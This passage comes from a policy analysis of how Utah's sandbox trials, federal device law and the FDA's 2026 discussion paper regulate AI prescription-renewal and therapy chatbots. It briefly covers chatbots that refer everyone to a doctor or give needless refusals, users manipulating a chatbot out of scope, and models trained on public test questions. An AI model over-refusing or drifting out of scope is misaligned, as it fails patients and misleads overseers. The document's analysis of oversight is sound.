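Utah has moved in the opposite direction through a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time. In January 2026, Utah announced its first prescription trial, with the company Doctronic. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the AI could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including depression.

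Patients confirm their identity and answer a chatbot's questions about their history. The system checks the original prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. Doctors reviewed every renewal during the first phase. The company could originally leave that phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but Utah later required 250 for each group of drugs and the office's approval.

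In March, Utah signed a second agreement, with Legion Health, that covers only psychiatric drugs. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI may renew maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. It may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or any controlled substance. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. These safeguards depend on AI detecting mental states, a use that Illinois forbids for therapists.

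The human checks become lighter in three steps:

| Stage | Human review | Required agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | Above 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterwards, for every case | Above 99% |
| Later requests | Monthly random samples | Continued reporting |

The thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. They are easier to meet than they seem because most renewals are probably routine. If physicians would refuse one request in 200, software that approved everything would agree with them 99.5% of the time but miss every patient who should not get a renewal. A separate count of missed warning signs would be more informative. Utah requires such a count in its acne trial with Nolla Health, and the company cannot leave the first stage if the AI has missed any mandatory reason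 to stop.

The acne trial also goes further than the renewal trials. It lets AI issue first prescriptions, according to Lund (2026) in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. Two physicians must approve each prescription at the start, and the AI may prescribe only certain creams and gels for adults with milder acne.

Every prescription in these trials carries a licensed physician's name, even when that physician has not seen the request. Utah requires the companies to carry insurance for harm caused by the AI, and patients keep their right to sue. The companies therefore bear some of the financial risk, which they do not under Illinois's penalties for therapists.

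Doctors have objected to the trials. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt Doctronic's programme because renewed drugs can have side effects or interactions. Alan Smith, the board's head, said its members had learned of the programme from the news. The board has since set up a working group that advises on proposals. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* says that Legion's agreement has tighter limits but doesn't settle whether the renewals are safe at scale.

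Supporters can point out that a human has already chosen the drug, and that a patient who runs out of an antidepressant may also come to harm. Renewals are therefore a more sensible first test than therapy. The earlier prescription is less reassuring if the patient's condition has changed since the last appointment, because the AI may have only the patient's answers and a pharmacy record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines this weakness, comparing access to a full health record with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions.

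### When federal device law overrides state law

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But the AI deals with patients directly, so the exclusion for clinicians' software does not apply and the FDA could plausibly treat it as a device. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it could still decide to.

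Federal law may limit how Illinois can regulate therapy AI that counts as a medical device. Section 521 of the federal device statute bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones. Whether it blocks a state requirement depends partly on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker part sold through the 510(k) route, which had imposed few requirements specific to that part. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked such claims over a catheter with premarket approval, because the FDA had reviewed the catheter's own safety and effectiveness.

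Version C would probably take the De Novo route, which falls between these cases. If the FDA authorised it for use without a therapist, the company could argue that Illinois had added a requirement the agency chose not to impose. Illinois would answer that it regulates a profession. FDA regulations support that answer because they exempt state licensing requirements for the health professions from section 521. The company's best reply is that the Act does more than license the people who use the device, since it leaves nobody in Illinois who may offer it.

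Even if section 521 did not apply, a court could also block a state law for obstructing the FDA's work. Courts have ruled both ways in drug cases. In 2014 a federal judge stopped Massachusetts from banning an opioid that the FDA had approved, but in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld West Virginia's restrictions on an approved abortion pill. The argument would be weak for a product in TEMPO because the FDA has not evaluated the product's effectiveness. Section 521 would not protect version D from state law if version D is not a device.

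### Federal efforts to block state AI laws

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws more generally. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The Justice Department had taken part in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general AI law, but had not otherwise acted.

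States continued to legislate in the first half of the year, when 20 of them enacted 29 health AI laws, according to Manatt's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026). Tech Policy Press (2026) notes that both parties have supported laws on AI and mental health, which makes these laws difficult for Congress to target.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state therapy laws. The newsletter Transformer reported that month, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that none of the three major proposals on the most advanced AI would override stronger state laws. The therapy laws remain in force unless a court blocks them, so the company could sell version C in some states and face penalties for offering it in others.

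## Should the rules depend on how independently the software acts?

Rules for treatment software should depend partly on how independently it acts, because that affects whether anyone can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. But independence alone is a poor guide, because software that only advises a patient on insulin can do more harm than software that independently prescribes a mild skin cream. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that combines independence with the harm a wrong output could cause.

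The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* contains 26 questions, on which the agency took comments until 19 October under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. It is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. It sets no expectations about the evidence companies should submit, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what it describes.

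The FDA's discussion paper concerns only software that is already a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't help a company decide whether its software is one. If version A, the psychiatrist's ranked list, meets the four statutory criteria, it would not be a device and the paper would not apply to it.

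### The two axes

The first axis describes what the software does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a score for a patient's risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
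4. It acts alone.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA would ask for more evidence as risk rises along either axis.

The agency's examples show why it wants two measures. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin both rank high, even though the software only provides information. Among products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat ranks below one that starts a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. A test has already confirmed the strep infection, and a doctor can usually change a poorly chosen antibiotic. A clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding and can't be withdrawn once given.

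The FDA's grid resembles the international one that the EU uses, but it starts from the consequence of an error rather than the seriousness of the patient's condition.

### Why "talk to your doctor" changes little

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "recommend" and "should".

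The FDA judges what software's output leads people to do, because an answer can direct a patient's treatment without being phrased as advice. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about stopping an antidepressant. "People usually reduce the dose gradually" is general information. "On your dose, people usually take half a tablet for two weeks and then stop" tells the patient exactly what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't remove the instruction, and a patient who can't get an appointment for a month may follow it that evening.

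A company could make its chatbot refer everyone to a doctor instead. The FDA would count that as a possible harm too, because unnecessary referrals can cause anxiety, waste resources and erode trust. If a chatbot gives a crisis number whenever someone says they are exhausted, users may learn to ignore the number.

### Who can check the output?

The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to tell when an output is wrong. It raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this with criterion 4, independent review, which also depends on what the user can evaluate. But the paper does not change the FDA's policy on decision support.

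The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects to treating patient software as riskier by default. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider every step from output to clinical action, including who reviews the output and how qualified they are. That is a better test than who uses the software, but it would not help version C, the therapy chatbot, because the patient receives each reply before any clinician can review it.

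The Chamber's test also raises a problem with the first axis, which ranks supervised action below autonomous action. Supervision justifies the lower ranking only if it works. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafted plans, 45 harmful ones got past the therapists, while an autonomous tool that made equally serious mistakes in 4% of cases would produce 40. Before ranking a product lower because it is supervised, the FDA could ask the company to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

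### Where the four versions fall

The table gives a plausible position for each version of the depression tool, assuming the FDA treats it as a device.

| Version | What it does | Consequence of a wrong output | What could raise its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ranked list | Between non-directive and action-directing information | Moderate | Showing only the top treatment |
| B: drafted plan | Action-directing information | Moderate | Starting treatment when the therapist clicks "approve" |
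| C: therapy chatbot | Supervised or autonomous action | Severe | Removing the clinician's alerts |
| D: stress support | Non-directive information at first | Limited at first | A long conversation |

**Version A** is specific to the patient, and putting one drug first steers the psychiatrist towards it. But the psychiatrist sees the alternatives and has the training to compare them. A poor choice may leave the patient on a drug that doesn't help for several weeks. It can occasionally cause more serious harm, for example by triggering mania in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, so the consequence is more than limited.

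**Version B** is more directive because a complete plan leaves the therapist less to decide. It still only provides information as long as the therapist has to carry out the plan. If the software automatically sends exercises to the patient and books the sessions once the therapist approves, it acts under supervision, and the quality of the therapist's review matters more.

**Version C** would not move much lower on the FDA's grid if its maker argued that the chatbot only informs because the patient decides whether to do an exercise. The FDA places insulin advice high on the grid even though the patient decides whether to inject. The argument is also weaker for talking therapy than for drugs, because the conversation is itself the treatment. A missed suicidal crisis puts the consequence at the severe end. Whether version C counts as supervised depends on what supervision means. A clinician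 who reads conversations during the session has a better claim to be supervising than one who waits for alerts.

**Version D** shows why a single position can mislead. A user asks how to stay calm before a presentation, and the chatbot suggests slow breathing. Twenty messages later, the user mentions sleeping badly for a month and seeing no point in work, then says an antidepressant makes them feel flat and asks how people come off it. If the chatbot replies with a schedule for stopping, it has started to direct an action. An error could now cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, whereas bad advice about the presentation would have wasted ten minutes.

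According to Innolitics, the FDA would assess such products over realistic conversations, so the company could not rate version D on its opening reply alone. It could keep version D lower on the grid by making it stop at questions about medication and offer a referral, but it would have to show that this still works after fifty messages. If the company keeps version D outside device law, the grid does not apply, however far the conversation drifts.

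### An examination for software

The FDA doubts that its usual way of testing software suits generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying that testing has relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI devices. Medical schools similarly can't test a student on every patient the student might meet, so they examine a range of abilities and then watch the student practise.

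The FDA calls its version a competency-based approach. A company would first run many tests without patients, which the agency calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. The company would test the finished product, because instructions and safeguards can make the same language model behave very differently.

Innolitics lists ten elements the FDA might examine. The last column suggests how a company could test each in version C.

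| Element | What the FDA would examine | Possible test for version C |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow, missing or excessive escalation; false reassurance | A patient hints at suicide only in the fifteenth message |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation by the user, drift, needless refusals | A patient repeatedly asks for help to stop a drug |
| Uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated claims | A patient asks whether a disputed treatment works |
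| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, special populations | A patient in therapy for depression describes a past manic episode |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, premature conclusions | Constant tiredness might come from a thyroid disorder |
| Calculation | Doses, units, implausible values | A questionnaire score is higher than the maximum |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | A patient wants to end the session |
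| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | The same crisis appears in twenty different wordings |
| Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, literacy | A patient describes despair in regional slang |
| Acting through other tools | Planning, tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The chatbot can cancel a clinic appointment |

A company would test only the elements that matter for its product's use and risk, and would set the scoring rules and pass mark in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the company and the language model's developer. The FDA would apply the same condition if another language model did the grading.

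The FDA also asks whether outside bodies could maintain the test sets or run parts of the assessment. Innolitics favours a common test because FDA reviewers could compare scores across products. But developers could prepare for a common test more easily, especially if its questions became public. The FDA recognises that a model may have seen public test questions during training, that scores may cluster near the top, and that the questions may not represent real patients.

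### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The second stage could take five forms, in increasing order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the software on data from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The software works in a live clinic, but its outputs do not affect anyone's care.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients.
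4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the software's handling of real cases.
5. **A prospective study.** Researchers follow patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The first two forms suit version B well. The company could have it draft plans from old therapy notes, or in a working clinic without showing them to the therapists, and then compare its plans with the therapists' own. The company would learn little about version C from either form. What a patient writes next depends on what the chatbot has written, so the company could use an old transcript to test one reply but not the conversation that would have followed.

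Actors can hold a whole conversation with version C and act out a suicidal crisis without putting anyone in danger. But because the actors aren't depressed, only a prospective study of patients can show whether they get better, which is also why the FDA's advisers asked for well-controlled trials in November 2025. The discussion paper suggests that some devices could do without a prospective study, but it does not rule out requiring one, and a product in the top corner of the grid is a poor candidate for the exemption.

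When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with a median practicing clinician. The choice could decide whether a product passes. If the median therapist often misses indirect references to suicide, software could match that therapist and still miss many. A panel sets a higher standard, though perhaps one that few working therapists would meet. The agency also asks how many cases such a comparison needs, since these studies may have less statistical power than an ordinary effectiveness trial.

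### Does a good score show that a device is safe?

The proposal may be less new than it sounds. Covington notes that its methods correspond to familiar parts of device review, such as performance testing before sale and clinical validation. The Chamber objects to the term "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants tests of defined tasks, such as gathering relevant information and recognising when to escalate.

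The dispute is partly about words, since the FDA's ten elements already include those tasks. But the comparison with doctors can mislead. An examiner can assume that a doctor who handles one description of chest pain will also handle a slightly different one. Language models have given different answers to the same medical question on repeated runs, so one correct answer is weaker evidence that a model will get the next case right. Doctors also spend years in supervised practice after their exams, and a licensing board can discipline them later.

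Benchmarks have the advantage that they can be much larger than trials. A company can simulate 3,000 crises far more easily than it can recruit the roughly 3,000 patients needed to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. But the results apply only to crises like the simulated ones, and people who write test cases may not anticipate a real patient's jokes, silences or spelling mistakes. Benchmarks are therefore better at showing that a chatbot is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

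Automated grading adds further uncertainty. In Flathers and colleagues' audit of mental health advice, the automated judge found referrals to a professional more often than human coders did. An independent model can make the same mistake as the model it is grading, because both may have learned from similar text. Innolitics proposes that clinicians grade a sample by hand to check the automated judge. That sample should include many crises, since a judge could agree with clinicians on thousands of routine replies and still miss the few dangerous ones.

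### Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept less certainty before sale if a company promises closer monitoring afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of the supervising, although someone would then have to evaluate that software too.

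Innolitics, which advises companies on device applications, has argued for this exchange since 2024. It reasons that a study before sale describes one version of the product in one group of patients, months before launch, and may bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted, and it continues after the model changes. The argument is sound but limited. Innolitics would benefit if more companies could afford to enter the market, but a company's finances do affect which treatments patients can get.

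However, monitoring finds a harm only after someone has suffered it. Relying on monitoring is much easier to justify for version B, where a therapist may notice a weak plan and change it, than for version C, where patients who get worse may drop out of the data and a suicide is irreversible. Even a complete record of conversations can't show whether a patient would have done better with another treatment, because it contains no comparison group.

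If the FDA accepted this exchange for a therapy chatbot, it could limit the number of patients at first and allow more only after seeing the results. It could also decide in advance when the company would have to suspend the product, such as after a certain number of missed crises. Without such a condition, a company might respond to bad results with more monitoring.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA asks how to divide responsibility for monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and professional societies. A clinic that prescribes version C may know that a patient went to hospital but be unable to see the preceding conversation. The company has that conversation but may never hear about the hospital visit. A sensible division would require the clinic and the company to share this information with each other.

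### Changes to the underlying model

The examination before sale would also provide a baseline for judging later changes. After introducing a new model, prompt or safeguard, the company could repeat the tests and check whether performance had declined. The FDA is considering options for handling such changes that range from documenting them internally to obtaining authorisation first. A change control plan approved in advance could cover some updates, but Hall Render notes that many changes to generative systems are hard to specify ahead of time.

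The language model's developer may also change the model, sometimes without the device company's knowledge. Innolitics suggests running a fixed set of tests every night to detect this. These tests would probably catch a large change in behaviour, but a small set could miss one that affects only rare conversations.

To give reviewers more information about these models, the FDA proposes voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies adapt for particular products. Its developer would send the FDA confidential information, such as:

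- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data;
- its known limitations and failures in health care;
- benchmark results for different groups of people;
- its safeguards, and the availability of audit logs;
- the developer's commitments to announce updates.

With the developer's permission, a device company could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

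This could save work when many companies build on the same model. It would do little to keep version B outside device law, because criterion 4 concerns what the therapist can review, and only the FDA would see the confidential file. The file would also be of limited use once the model changed, unless the developer updated it.

It is uncertain whether developers would take part. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Innolitics thinks a file could attract business from device companies. That is plausible for developers that want health care customers, but those that earn most of their money elsewhere may prefer to keep their training data secret. Large device companies could press for a file in their contracts.

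### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, supports the two-axis idea but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on each axis. It warns that without them, two companies could describe similar devices differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard.

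It also warns against sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how software is described brings a much larger regulatory burden and companies design to avoid the stricter rules rather than to reduce risk. The EU's rules for therapy software support this concern, since removing a useful depression questionnaire could help a company argue for a lower class. The solution is less clear, because requirements that rise smoothly with risk avoid such incentives but make it harder for a company to know what it must do. Worked examples, especially of software near a boundary, would help more than another general definition.

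The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Almost any commenter could endorse that aim, but commenters disagree about how to achieve it, and did so before the paper appeared. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient both before and after devices go on sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

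Opinion was similarly divided in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements. The FDA is now considering accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, and companies that want this exchange would find it hard to justify opposing the monitoring.

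### Can the FDA do this under current law?

The paper does not address the FDA's legal authority, so a company can't assume that the agency could adopt all of the paper's ideas immediately. The testing is the easiest part to fit into existing law. The FDA already requires performance tests and can write special controls for a new type of device, so it could ask for benchmarks one product at a time.

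The case for accepting less certainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards is weaker. A De Novo device must still offer reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before it is sold, and although monitoring can support that assurance, it cannot simply postpone it. The Chamber adds that the statute and regulations, not the grid, determine a device's class, predicate and route to market. Version C could therefore fall in the highest corner of the grid and still be placed in class II, if special controls were enough to manage its risks.

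Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that do a doctor's work and expect confusion among regulators. An examination modelled on medical training looks rather like a licence, and licensing is a matter for the states. The FDA can answer that it would be testing a product for a stated use, as it does with other devices. Passing would not make the software a licensed professional, and Illinois would still forbid a company to offer version C as therapy.

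### What happens next

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November the FDA still planned to develop a policy. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA's discussion paper would inform "the development of future guidance". Covington thinks that could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

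The FDA began to make policy through individual decisions before then. It accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them. The same could happen with therapy chatbots. If the FDA authorises version C through De Novo before it finishes its guidance, the special controls for that product would apply to later products of the same type.
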